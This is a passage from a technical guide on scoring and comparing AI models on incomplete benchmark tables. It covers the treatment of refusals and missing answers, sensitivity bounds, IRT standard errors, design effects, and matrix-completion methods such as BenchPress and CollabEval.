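| Leave out refusals, count unreadable answers as wrong | 60 / 90 | 67% correct |
| Count both as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% correct |
| Measure refusal, leave out unreadable answers | 10 / 95 | 11% refused |

The choice of rule moves the accuracy score by up to 11 points, which is enough to reorder many leaderboards.

School testing has no single convention either. According to Dai (2021), testing programmes commonly score skipped questions as wrong or partly right, and treat questions the examinee never reached as wrong or as never given. The same programme may use one rule for calibration and another for estimating ability. Dai (2025) describes an assessment that gives a skipped multiple-choice question a score of one divided by the number of options, and treats an off-task response in its writing test as if the examinee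 had never received the question.

Lord (1974), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses*, rejected the practice of scoring omissions as wrong. As Pohl and Becker explain his argument, the practice ignores the chance that the examinee could have solved the item. Their own simulation shows that leaving omissions out can be just as harmful. In each row below, 30% of all the responses are missing:

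| Responses missing | Error in average ability if scored as wrong | Error if left out |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| 15% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones | −0.38 | +0.45 |
| No right answers and 60% of wrong ones | 0.00 | +0.96 |

Scoring missing answers as wrong is correct only if all of them would have been wrong, and leaving them out is correct only if right and wrong answers are equally likely to be missing. The middle row, where neither condition holds, is probably the most realistic. Test-takers often skip questions they expect to get wrong, especially if the test penalises wrong answers more heavily than blanks. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* gives such tests as a typical case of responses missing not at random. An AI benchmark with this penalty gives developers the same reason to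 train models to abstain.

The table is based on the assumption that a right or wrong answer lies behind every omission, which isn't always sensible for an AI model. If the aim is to measure how useful the model is, a refusal should count as a response and score 0, because someone who asks for help with algebra and is refused gets no help.

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. This matters for tests meant to measure knowledge, such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Stanford AIMS Lab describes as a proxy for the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Counting refusals as wrong could understate the model's knowledge, and someone who later got past the refusals could still obtain it. Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the model may refuse the most dangerous questions and answer the rest. It's better to test a version of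 the model that doesn't refuse, if the developer can provide one.

Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the correct response on benchmarks of harmful requests is often a refusal. Treating these refusals as missing would delete most of what the benchmark is meant to measure. The analyst should also check whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, because only a refusal by the model is evidence of its disposition. Qu and colleagues give safety refusals as an example of data that are missing completely at random, but elsewhere they give items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data that are not. The first description is hard to accept in general, since refusals depend on the content of the prompt.

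Invalid outputs are easier to classify when the evaluator knows what caused them. If the evaluator's connection failed, the item should be run again. If the model used up its token limit or didn't follow the required format, a failure is usually the right score, because a user with the same settings would have the same problem. If the grader crashed, the model's response still exists and a different grader can score it. An evaluator who saves the raw output and a reason for every empty cell can apply another rule later without repeating the test.

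### How far could the missing answers move the score?

Even when nobody knows why the cells are empty, the analyst can work out the worst and best cases. Suppose a model has recorded answers for 80 of a test's 100 items, and 56 of them are right, an average of 70%. Its score on the full test would be 56% if all 20 missing answers were wrong and 76% if they were all right.

A rival answers all 100 items and scores 65%. The first model's average is higher, but 65% lies inside its range, so we can't rank the two on the full test without an assumption about the missing answers. A sensitivity analysis varies that assumption and records when the conclusion changes:

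| Assumed success rate on the 20 empty cells | Full score | Position, if every difficulty is 0 | Compared with the rival (65%, position 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 0.24 | Behind |
| 25% | 61% | 0.45 | Behind |
| 45% | 65% | 0.62 | Level |
| 70% | 70% | 0.85 | Ahead |
| 100% | 76% | 1.15 | Ahead |

The first model is ahead only if it would have solved more than nine (45%) of the 20 missing items. It solved 70% of the items it did answer. A drop from 70% to 45% would be surprising if a random server fault had caused the gaps, but much less so if the developer had chosen which results to release.

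These limits apply to the score on these 100 items. They don't include the uncertainty about how the model would do on other items of the same kind, which a larger sample would reduce. The width of the worst-case range equals the share of cells that are empty, so only filling those cells can narrow it. A LiveCodeBench model that answered only the 713 problems in the oldest edition, and solved half of them, could have a full score anywhere from 34% to 66%.

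The worst case is often too pessimistic, and item difficulties can suggest a more plausible range. If other models' results show that the 20 missing items are half a unit harder than the 80 answered ones, the Rasch model predicts a success rate of about 59% on the missing items, which gives a full score of 68%. The analyst can then subtract a penalty from the AI model's position on the missing items only, and increase it until the order changes. Here the two models tie at a penalty of about 0.55 units. Reporting this figure is more informative than calling the result "robust", because a reader who suspects selective reporting can compare the figure with the size of the effect they suspect.

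To do the same on a full response matrix, the analyst should estimate item difficulties from the other models and hold them fixed while changing the doubtful cells. Otherwise the invented responses will also change the difficulties and shift the scores of models whose results are complete. If two models both have gaps, their order is certain only when the lowest possible score of one is above the highest possible score of the other.

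### Modelling the gaps

A more ambitious approach is to model the gaps together with the responses. A selection model combines an item response model with a formula for how the chance of an empty cell depends on the response:

P(response, gap) = P(response) × P(gap | response)

A pattern-mixture model splits the same probability the other way:

P(response, gap) = P(gap) × P(response | gap)

The pattern-mixture form describes how responses in the empty cells differ from those in the filled ones, as the penalty in the last example did. The selection form is convenient when the analyst has a theory about why results are missing, such as a developer's rule for what to publish. The pattern-mixture form is easier to explain, since its main assumption is about how well the AI model would have done on the missing items.

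The difficulty with both is that the recorded data can't tell us what the missing responses were. For the model with 56 right, 24 wrong and 20 missing, here are three selection models that reproduce those counts exactly:

| True result on 100 items | Chance of losing a right answer | Chance of losing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 right, 30 wrong | 20% | 20% |
| 56 right, 44 wrong | 0% | 45% |
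| 76 right, 24 wrong | 26% | 0% |

All three fit perfectly, but they differ on whether the model ranks above or below its rival. A pattern-mixture model has the same problem, because the success rate on the empty cells can be anything from 0% to 100% without affecting the fit. Software can still return a single answer if the formula for the gaps is restrictive enough, but that answer depends on the formula.

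One common restriction is to assume that each test-taker has a general tendency to leave gaps, which may be correlated with ability. The program estimates this tendency from which cells are empty, in effect treating "filled or empty" as a second set of items. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) describes an earlier pattern-mixture model for omitted items that estimates the item parameters and the tendency to omit together.

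Pohl and Becker tested a version of this approach. When they generated gaps from such a tendency to omit, the method recovered average ability almost exactly. When they removed 60% of the wrong answers, it overestimated average ability by 0.93 units, hardly better than the 0.96 from ignoring the gaps. However, the estimated tendency to omit had a correlation of −0.92 with ability, which was a sign of a problem.

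That warning doesn't identify the right correction, however. Pohl and Becker set up the simulation with a general tendency to omit so that it would resemble the one with deleted wrong answers:

| How the gaps arose | Error if omissions are left out | Error if omissions are scored as wrong | Difference between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of wrong answers deleted | +0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
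| General tendency to omit | +0.04 | −0.93 | 0.96 |

An analyst who tried both scoring rules would see a difference of 0.96 units in either case and couldn't tell which estimate was nearly right. Measures of fit and correlations between the gaps didn't distinguish the two cases either, even with 3,000 test-takers.

An AI leaderboard has far fewer rows. With 30 models, an estimated correlation near zero between ability and missingness has a standard error of about 0.19, so a moderate relationship could go undetected. Missingness may also depend on the developer, in which case 30 models from five developers provide only about five independent examples. Selection and pattern-mixture models are therefore most useful for sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the unknown quantities and reports how the ranking changes.

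New responses can settle questions that these statistical models can't. Suppose an independent evaluator picks ten of the 20 empty cells at random, runs the AI model on them under the original settings and gets eight correct answers. The model now has 64 correct answers out of 90, so its full score must lie between 64% and 74%, and it needs only two more correct answers from the last ten items to pass the rival's 65%. Because the evaluator chose the cells at random, the result is also fair evidence about the ten that are still empty, which it wouldn't be if the developer had picked them. If the model is no longer available, the range stays at 56% to 76%.

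## Work out how uncertain each position and each difference is

Running a model on more items fills in its missing answers, but chance also affects the answers already recorded. The likelihood used to estimate the model's position also gives the standard error of that estimate and each item's contribution.

### Derive the standard error

Under the 2PL, P rises with position at a rate of aP(1 − P). The log-likelihood therefore changes with θ at a rate of

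slope = Σ a(x − P)

and the estimate is the position where this slope is zero. At the model's true position, each response x differs from P only by chance and has a variance of P(1 − P). The slope there averages zero and, if the responses are independent, has a variance of

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

This sum over the answered items is the Fisher information, or information for short. The slope also falls by about I for every unit that θ rises. If chance makes the slope too high by some amount, the estimate has to move up by that amount divided by I to bring the slope back to zero. The slope is typically off by √I, so the estimate is typically off by √I / I:

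SE ≈ 1 / √I(θ)

In the first example, the easy items have difficulty −1, the hard ones have +1 and every discrimination is 1. Model A, at θ = 0, is one unit from every item, so each of its 100 responses carries 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 units of information. The total is 19.7 and the standard error is 0.226. Model B, at θ = 0.5, gets 0.149 from each of its 20 easy items and 0.235 from each of its 80 hard ones, for a total of 21.8 and a standard error of 0.214.

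This formula works less well for models that pass or fail nearly everything, because their likelihood is lopsided. Suppose a model solves 19 of 20 items with difficulty 0. Its estimate is 2.9 with a standard error of about 1.0, so the usual interval runs from 0.9 to 5.0. An interval that contains every position with a reasonably high likelihood runs from 1.4 to 5.8. Its upper end is higher because a single failure is weak evidence about how high the position could be.

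### Why a count of responses overstates precision

When a strong model succeeds on a very easy item, or a weak model fails on a very hard one, the result was nearly certain beforehand, so we learn little from it about the model's position.

| Distance between model and item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from one response (a = 1) | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
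| Approximate number of items for a standard error of 0.2 | 100 | 127 | 238 | 553 | 1,415 |

A model that answered 1,000 items, each four units too easy for it, has 17.7 units of information, which is less than A has from 100 items. If a leaderboard published only the number of responses, that model's position would look ten times better measured than A's.

High discrimination raises an item's information near its difficulty but lowers it further away. For a model at the item's difficulty, an item with a = 3 gives 2.25 units of information, nine times as much as an item with a = 1. For a model two units away on the scale, it gives only 0.022, about a fifth as much as the item with a = 1. Because the formula squares a, errors in discrimination have a large effect. If an item has an apparent discrimination of 10 and a true one of 3, the formula overstates its information at its difficulty by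 a factor of 11.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* used 12 models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks to measure how many items add almost no information about a model's position, meaning less than 0.0001 units. At the strongest model's position, 88% of items fell below that threshold, compared with 70% at the weakest model's position and 21% at the 25th percentile. These figures treat each estimated difficulty as exact, which is doubtful with only 12 models. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty reduced the shares to between 0% and 9%, so some items that appear useless may be closer in difficulty to the models' positions than their estimates suggest.

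### The difference between two models

If the item difficulties are known, the errors in A's and B's positions are independent and their variances add:

SE(θB − θA) = √(0.226² + 0.214²) = 0.311

B is 0.5 ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 1.11. Adjusting for difficulty restored the right order, but 100 responses per model are too few to establish that B is better. Distinguishing an observed difference of 0.5 from zero would take about 150 responses per model, with the same mixes of items.

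Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap, a common shortcut, is too strict a test of whether the models differ. When the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the positions are 2.8 standard errors apart, but the separate 95% intervals overlap until the positions are 3.9 standard errors apart.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* compared the models directly and found that only 2 of the 66 pairs were clearly separated, despite the 29,309 items. That number seems doubtful. If two models answered every item and scored about 50%, each average would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so even a two-point difference would normally be clear. The wide intervals may come from the study's approximation, which puts uncertainty only on the last layer of each neural network. The study checked its predicted chances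 of success against held-out responses, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the intervals around positions have the right width.

### Add the error in the link

In practice the analyst also has to estimate how much harder the hard items are. Suppose the estimated gap is 2 units, with a standard error of 0.3. If the easy items stay at −1 and the hard items are δ units harder than estimated, both models' positions should move up. Each moves by δ times the share of its information that comes from hard items, because the slope depends only on the distance between θ and b.

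Hard items supply 20% of A's information and 86% of B's. An error of δ therefore moves A by 0.20δ and B by 0.86δ, and 0.66δ remains in the difference. With a standard error of 0.3 for the gap, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.311² + (0.66 × 0.3)²) = 0.369

and its interval widens to −0.22 to 1.22. If both models had answered 50 easy and 50 hard items, most of the error would have cancelled. Hard items would then have supplied 50% of A's information and 61% of B's.

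| Items answered | Standard error, difficulties known | Standard error, gap uncertain | 95% interval, gap uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 80 easy and 20 hard, B 20 easy and 80 hard | 0.311 | 0.369 | −0.22 to 1.22 |
| Both 50 easy and 50 hard | 0.321 | 0.323 | −0.13 to 1.13 |
| A 800 easy and 200 hard, B 200 easy and 800 hard | 0.098 | 0.222 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Both 500 easy and 500 hard | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.29 to 0.71 |

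If the item difficulties were known, ten times as many responses would cut the standard error by two-thirds. When the difficulty gap between the two kinds of item is uncertain and the mixes are lopsided, the same increase cuts it by only 40%, because testing A and B on more items of the same kinds gives little information about how the two kinds compare. Better links between the kinds or a more even mix would help more.

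Linking the two groups with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 226 responses, assuming that bridging models at θ = 0 give half of them to easy items and half to hard ones, and that all items within a group have the same difficulty. Each response carries 0.197 units of information, so with n responses per group, each group's difficulty relative to the bridging models has a variance of 1/(0.197n). The variance of the gap is twice that, and setting it equal to 0.3² gives n ≈ 113. Halving the standard error to 0.15 would take four times as many responses.

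Independent errors in item difficulties, by contrast, largely cancel out. If 100 equally informative items each have a difficulty error of 0.26, A's position moves by only about 0.026.

Publishing one standard error per model can also mislead when the link is uncertain. With the easy items fixed at −1, the standard errors are 0.233 for A and 0.336 for B. Combining them as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.41 for the difference, but the correct value is 0.37. Fixing the hard items instead would change both models' standard errors but not the correct value for the difference. The analyst should publish the standard errors of important differences, or the covariances needed to calculate them.

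### Choose how to carry item uncertainty into positions

The quickest method is to estimate the item parameters once and then treat them as exact. Takayama and Shimizu did this when they compared positions for 22 models with results from two leaderboards. They call the resulting uncertainties fixed-item standard errors and note that these omit uncertainty in the item parameters. In the running example, this method gives a standard error of 0.311 instead of 0.369. It is reasonable when the items were calibrated on a large and varied group of models, or when the models being compared answered nearly the same mix of items.

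Joint Bayesian fitting lets the positions and item parameters vary together. In an MCMC draw where the hard items are 0.3 units harder than their average across draws, B tends to be 0.26 higher and A 0.06 higher. In the running example, with weak priors, B would be ahead in about 91% of draws. Treating the difficulties as exact would raise that to about 95%.

Faster approximations need checking. When *Laplace-PSN-IRT* let both discrimination and difficulty vary, its predicted chances of success were typically 18 to 26 percentage points away from the rates observed in held-out responses. Holding discrimination fixed reduced the error to about 8 points, but the results then left out uncertainty about discrimination.

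A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and repeating the fit on each one. Redrawing the calibrating models shows how much the item estimates depend on which models took the test, and redrawing the items shows how much the positions depend on which items the models answered. Neither is enough for the comparison of A and B. If the analyst redraws only the items A and B answered and keeps the difficulties fixed, the result will be close to 0.311, because the link never changes.

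Takayama and Shimizu tested both kinds of bootstrap in simulations with 25 to 1,000 models or items, using 200 resamples for each dataset. The results agreed closely with a formula-based standard error and with the actual spread of the estimates. This supports the methods when responses are independent, as they were in these simulations, but doesn't show how well the methods work on a leaderboard with many related models.

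Bootstrap resampling can also disconnect an incomplete table. If only three of 30 models bridge two blocks of the table, about 4% of resamples will contain none of the three. With only one bridging model, the figure is 36%. In those resamples, a prior would determine the gap between the blocks without any warning. The analyst should check that the blocks are still connected in each resample, or resample the bridging models separately from the others. Similarly, resampling easy and hard items separately keeps each model's mix of the two the same.

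Another option is to simulate new responses from the fitted item response model and refit the model to them. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) does this for AI graders, to check whether the model can recover the graders' abilities and the difficulty of the responses they graded. It simulates every grader–response pair, but an analyst with an incomplete table can leave the same cells empty in each simulation, which preserves the links between AI models. However, the simulated data always follow the item response model's formula, so the estimated errors will be too small if the real responses do not.

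### Why thinly tested models look average

Priors keep estimates finite, but they also pull positions towards the centre of the prior. This is called shrinkage. If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it counts as one unit of information located at 0. The estimate becomes roughly

θ with prior ≈ θ without prior × I / (I + 1)

The next table shows this for a model whose responses alone would put it at 2, assuming each response carries 0.2 units of information.

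| Responses | Position with the prior | Standard error without the prior | Standard error with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 1.71 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A second model whose 100 responses alone put it at 1.5 would have an estimate of 1.43 with the prior included. It would rank above the first model if that model had only five responses, but below it if both had 100. Five responses leave the first model's position so uncertain that the prior supplies half of the estimate, so they don't show that the model is average.

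Shrinkage is often sensible, because an extreme score on five items is probably partly luck. It is a bigger problem when readers are looking for outliers. On a scale of readiness to refuse, a model that complies with nearly every harmful request might have a true position of −2 but would be estimated at −1 after five responses, and readers might overlook it. An analyst can publish the estimate with and without the prior, or state how much of the information came from the responses. Giving newer models their own prior, as with targeted testing, also helps.

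Kang also used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but it had little influence because every filled cell held so many trials.

### Repeated runs are not new items

Suppose an evaluator runs each of A's 100 items ten times. Treating these as 1,000 independent responses reduces A's standard error from 0.226 to 0.071. The smaller error is right only if the runs are independent and each is correct with the probability that the formula predicts. If A always gives the same answer to the same item, the extra runs add no information and the standard error is still 0.226.

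The usual correction is the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group. For a position on a common scale, ρ should be the correlation that remains after accounting for the model's position and the item's difficulty. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs per item give a design effect of 5.5. A's standard error is then 0.17, and unlimited runs per item would reduce it only to 0.16.

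*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses more than 100,000 pairs of models to measure how much repeating questions helps. It separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For differences between models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. When two training runs from the same checkpoint were compared on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise.

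Averaging several runs can therefore make comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two models that answer each problem once need to differ by about 11 percentage points to be told apart if the analyst compares their averages without matching questions. Matching the questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

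How much repeated answers help depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. Repeats at a temperature of zero should help even less. Wang studied only tests of correctness, so these ratios may not hold for dispositions.

Matching also works only on items that both models answered. A and B can share at most 20 easy and 20 hard items, so the rest of their responses can't be matched. An item response model recovers some of the benefit of matching by adjusting for difficulty, but it can't remove the effect of an item's other quirks when only A or only B answered it.

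### Items that come in groups

The standard error formula also assumes that items give independent evidence once we know the model's position. Stanford AIMS Lab calls this local independence and warns that a shared reading passage or prompt template can violate it. Analysts can check for violations by looking for pairs of items where models that do better than predicted on one also tend to do better than predicted on the other. Hardy and colleagues found such pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard under every factor structure they tested, including those with a separate factor for each benchmark.

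Items in tests of dispositions are especially likely to be correlated because their prompts often come from a modest number of templates, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Suppose A's and B's items each come in groups of ten, with a remaining correlation of 0.2 within each group. The design effect is then 2.8, so 100 items give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If the item difficulties are known, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.311 to 0.52. Even a design effect of 1.5 widens an interval by about 22.5%, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

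*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a larger effect. Four models each answered 120 prompts five times. In one comparison between prompts in different languages, the design effect was 3.83, so the 20 answers to a prompt carried about as much information as five independent ones. Pooling the two sets of prompts first would have raised the design effect to 5.35, because the difference between languages would have counted as similarity within prompts.

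The same study did not apply this correction when comparing models. Every model had answered every prompt, so anything unusual about a prompt affected all four and largely cancelled out. In an unbalanced table, this happens only for the items the models share. Applying a design effect to every item would therefore overstate the uncertainty when comparing models that share many items. Ignoring it would make models that answered different groups of items look too well separated.

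If the analyst doesn't know ρ, the responses can provide the correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error for averages, which adds the products of the deviations of every pair of scores in the same group. The corresponding formula for a position uses the terms from the slope:

SE = √[Σ over groups (Σ a(x − P))²] / I

The inner sum runs over the items in one group. If the errors in a group tend to have the same sign, its squared total is large and the standard error rises. If the errors are independent, the standard error is close to 1/√I. This estimate needs a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values that models express, cites a usual minimum of about 50. It also reports that when models are the groups, tests on 11 to 20 models give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

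With fewer groups, the analyst can add a separate term for each model's tendency on each group of items, which psychometricians call a testlet. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* fits a Rasch model with testlet terms to AI graders. The analyst can also use a bootstrap that redraws whole groups. Jo and Wilson did this with rephrased questions, keeping all the phrasings of a question together. They note that most benchmarks have just one phrasing per question, often written by the same people. This can create dependence across the whole test, which no grouping of its items would reveal.

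### Models that are related

Related models make the item estimates less certain. Suppose 72 models come in families of six, and models in the same family have a remaining correlation of 0.3 on each item. The design effect is 2.5, so the 72 models provide about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the standard error of a typical difficulty rises from 0.26 to 0.42. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole families rather than individual models. Hardy and colleagues included a term for each contributor to the leaderboard, because contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 4% for model architecture.

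If the two models being compared are related, the formula can overstate the uncertainty of their difference, even though it understates the uncertainty of the item difficulties. Related models tend to make the same unexpected mistakes on shared items, and these mistakes cancel out in the difference.

A few bridging models can determine the position of a whole block, so they need particular care. Suppose four models supply the 113 responses per group, and each finds the hard items relatively easier or harder than other models do, by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging over the four leaves an error of 0.2, however many items each one answers. This raises the standard error of the gap from 0.30 to 0.36, and that of the difference between A and B from 0.37 to 0.39. If the four were versions of one model with the same tendency, the standard error of the difference between A and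 B would be about 0.45.

Differences in how evaluators ran the test can move positions without widening any interval. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that had answered the same MMLU questions on two leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's generated answer was right. The right-or-wrong results tended to place models higher, even with the same item parameters. Treating each model's most probable option as its answer removed much of the average difference in scores, so the shift came largely from what each leaderboard recorded. If model A's results came from one leaderboard and model B's from the other, more responses would narrow the interval around their difference but would not remove this shift.

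## Use matrix completion without treating predictions as results

New responses cost money, and some models are no longer available to run. Matrix completion predicts the missing responses instead. It assumes that a few factors explain the whole table, estimates them from the filled cells and uses them to predict the empty ones. Recommendation systems use the same technique to guess how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen. The predictions can be useful, but they are not new responses, and treating them as if they were causes problems.

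### Factor the table

Low-rank completion gives each model a short list of numbers, u, and each item a list of the same length, v. The prediction for a cell is

prediction = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uᵣvᵣ

and the length of the lists, r, is the rank. LiveCodeBench's table has 75,960 cells, but a rank-2 description of it needs only 2 × (72 + 1,055) = 2,254 numbers, so the filled cells can in principle determine the rest.

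The usual way to find the lists is alternating least squares. Here is a small table to which a rank of 1 fits exactly:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | |
| Model C | −1 | | −3 |

1. Give every item a starting value, such as v = 1.
2. Hold the items fixed. For each model, find the u with the smallest squared error over its filled cells, which is Σvx / Σv².
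3. Hold the models fixed and do the same for each item, using Σux / Σu².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then multiply u by v to predict the empty cells.

In the first round, the models get 2, 3 and −2, and the items get 0.59, 1.23 and 1.50. The predictions are 4.5 for B on item 3 and −2.5 for C on item 2. A second round moves them to 5.2 and −2.3, and they settle at 6 and −2. These final values fit the known scores, since B's are twice A's and C's are A's with the sign reversed.

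Real tables don't fit this neatly, so most programs add a penalty λ on large values, which changes the formula in step 2 to Σvx / (Σv² + λ). Like a prior, the penalty shrinks the estimates for models with few results.

Matrix completion needs the same links between AI models as an item response model does. If two blocks of the table share no models or items, doubling every u and halving every v in one block leaves the predictions inside it unchanged but changes every prediction for a model in one block on an item in the other. A penalty hides this problem, just as a prior does.

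### The 2PL is a low-rank model

The logit of a chance P is the logarithm of its odds, ln[P / (1 − P)]. Under the 2PL, the logit is a(θ − b), which one can write as

a(θ − b) = θ × a + 1 × (−ab)

The 2PL is a rank-2 factorisation in which the model's list is (θ, 1) and the item's is (a, −ab). For example, a model at θ = 0.5 and an item with a = 2 and b = 1 have the lists (0.5, 1) and (2, −2). Their product is 1 − 2 = −1, which corresponds to a 27% chance of success. The Rasch model fixes a at 1, and every further trait adds 1 to the rank. Qu and colleagues' constrained factorisation fits the 2PL in this form.

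*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that an item response model implies a table of logits with a very low rank, but not every low-rank table follows such a model. Completion can therefore capture cases where an item suits one model and not another. But it does not give a position θ unless the analyst adds the 2PL's restrictions, and a program that fits raw scores of 0 and 1 by least squares can predict a score of 1.1.

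### Guarantees that assume random gaps

The standard mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell was equally likely to be filled. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that public benchmark scores violate this assumption, since popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented.

*N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) reports that two common methods, Soft-Impute and USVT, have guarantees when gaps are completely random but fail in practice when the gaps depend on the recorded values or on hidden causes. In the paper's own tests, however, Soft-Impute predicted step counts and film ratings about as accurately as nearest-neighbour methods that compare single values, while USVT did worse. Nearest-neighbour methods that compare whole distributions of values predicted step counts far more accurately than all of these.

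In a larger comparison, *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) hid cells in 42 small data tables and measured error on a scale where always guessing the true mean of the hidden values gives 1. Soft-Impute had an error of 1.007 when the gaps were completely random and 3.372 when the chance of a gap depended on the hidden value itself. The error of their own method rose from 0.861 to 1.950. Changing the kind of gap therefore changed the error by a larger factor than changing the method did. Part of the increase may come from the scale, which divides by the spread of the hidden values, because that spread can be small when similar values go missing together. The tables also held data such as wine measurements and hospital records, not leaderboard scores.

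### Predict whole benchmarks from public scores

BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their filtered table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, shows what completion can do with public data. Its columns are whole benchmarks, so it predicts a model's average score and not its response to any item. It works in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits.
2. Standardise each benchmark, by subtracting the mean of its known scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
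3. Predict each cell as the model's average standardised score plus a rank-2 correction, which the program fits by alternating least squares with λ = 0.1.
4. Undo the first two steps to get back to percentages.

Without the rank-2 correction, this would be a 2PL for benchmarks, with the model's average standardised score as θ and the benchmark's standard deviation as a. But that θ is a plain average over whichever benchmarks the model took. If only strong models took a benchmark, an average score among them becomes 0 after step 2, the same as an average score on a benchmark that every model took. The correction then has to account for the difference in strength between the two groups of models.

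Two tests support a rank of 2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and completed the table at different ranks, and the error was lowest at rank 2. They also found that two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variance in parts of the table with no gaps. The second test is weaker than it looks because those parts were small. One had only four benchmarks, so it couldn't have more than four factors, and another had only six models.

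The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second factor separates coding and long-document benchmarks from web search and competition mathematics. A benchmark labelled "Safety" has one of the five weakest loadings on general capability, which hints that results on ability benchmarks may be a poor guide to a model's dispositions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores in turn and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, so half of the predictions missed by more than that. When GPT-5.5 predicted the scores from those of five similar models, with all the names removed, its median error was 4.7 points. With the names left in, the error fell to 3.5 points, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had memorized some published results.

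They also checked how often the predictions put two models in the right order on the same benchmark:

| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs that are not tied | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| True scores at least 2 points apart | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| True scores at least 5 points apart | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The last row leaves out the close pairs, which make up 23% of the total. As a rough estimate, the predictions ordered only about 56% of these close pairs correctly, little better than chance. The estimate is rough because it treats the published percentages as if they applied to all pairs pooled together, when they are medians across benchmarks. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often this close, less than five points apart.

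A harder test used 27 newer models, with each model's scores predicted from a table of models released before it. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement arises because the calculation counted the known scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, the median error over all 30 is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20, so roughly three-quarters of the real predictions had larger errors than that.

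BenchPress also estimates how reliable each prediction is. A second program learns to predict the size of the error from how much several completion methods differ on the cell and how well the table supports the prediction. Support is stronger when, for example, the model and the benchmark both have many known scores and other models or benchmarks track them closely. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions that this program rated most reliable, and 3.1 points among the top 60%.

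Even a prediction within 1.8 points of the actual score is little help in comparing models that differ by two points. Scores are easier to predict on benchmarks where all the models do about equally well, and the trust estimates take this into account. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model that has no close neighbour in the table, and such unusual new models are the ones evaluators most need to test.

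All of these error rates come from cells that somebody chose to fill. The table has 2,604 known scores and 8,568 empty cells, and hiding some of the known scores doesn't directly test predictions for the empty cells. If developers tend to omit benchmarks on which their models did badly, predictions for those benchmarks will be too high, and the measured error of 4.6 points won't reflect this. A direct test would be to pick some empty cells at random, run those evaluations and compare the results with the predictions.

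### Correct the predictions with a random sample

CollabEval, by Fisch and colleagues, also relies on choosing cells at random. It works with individual items and estimates a model's average score on a benchmark rather than its position θ. It uses anchor models, which have answered most of the items, to help evaluate target models, which have answered only a random sample.

1. Run each target model on its random sample of items.
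2. Split the sampled items into ten groups. For each group, hide the target models' responses to it, complete the table without them and record the predictions for the hidden cells.
3. For items that a target model never answered, average the predictions from the ten completed tables.
4. Average the model's predictions over all the items, then add its average error on the items it answered:

estimate = average prediction on all items + average of (response − prediction) on answered items

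The second term is the correction. If the predictions are typically 8 points too high on a random sample of items, they are probably about 8 points too high on the rest. Hiding the responses in step 2, which statisticians call cross-fitting, is essential because a program that had seen a response would predict something close to it, and the error would look too small.

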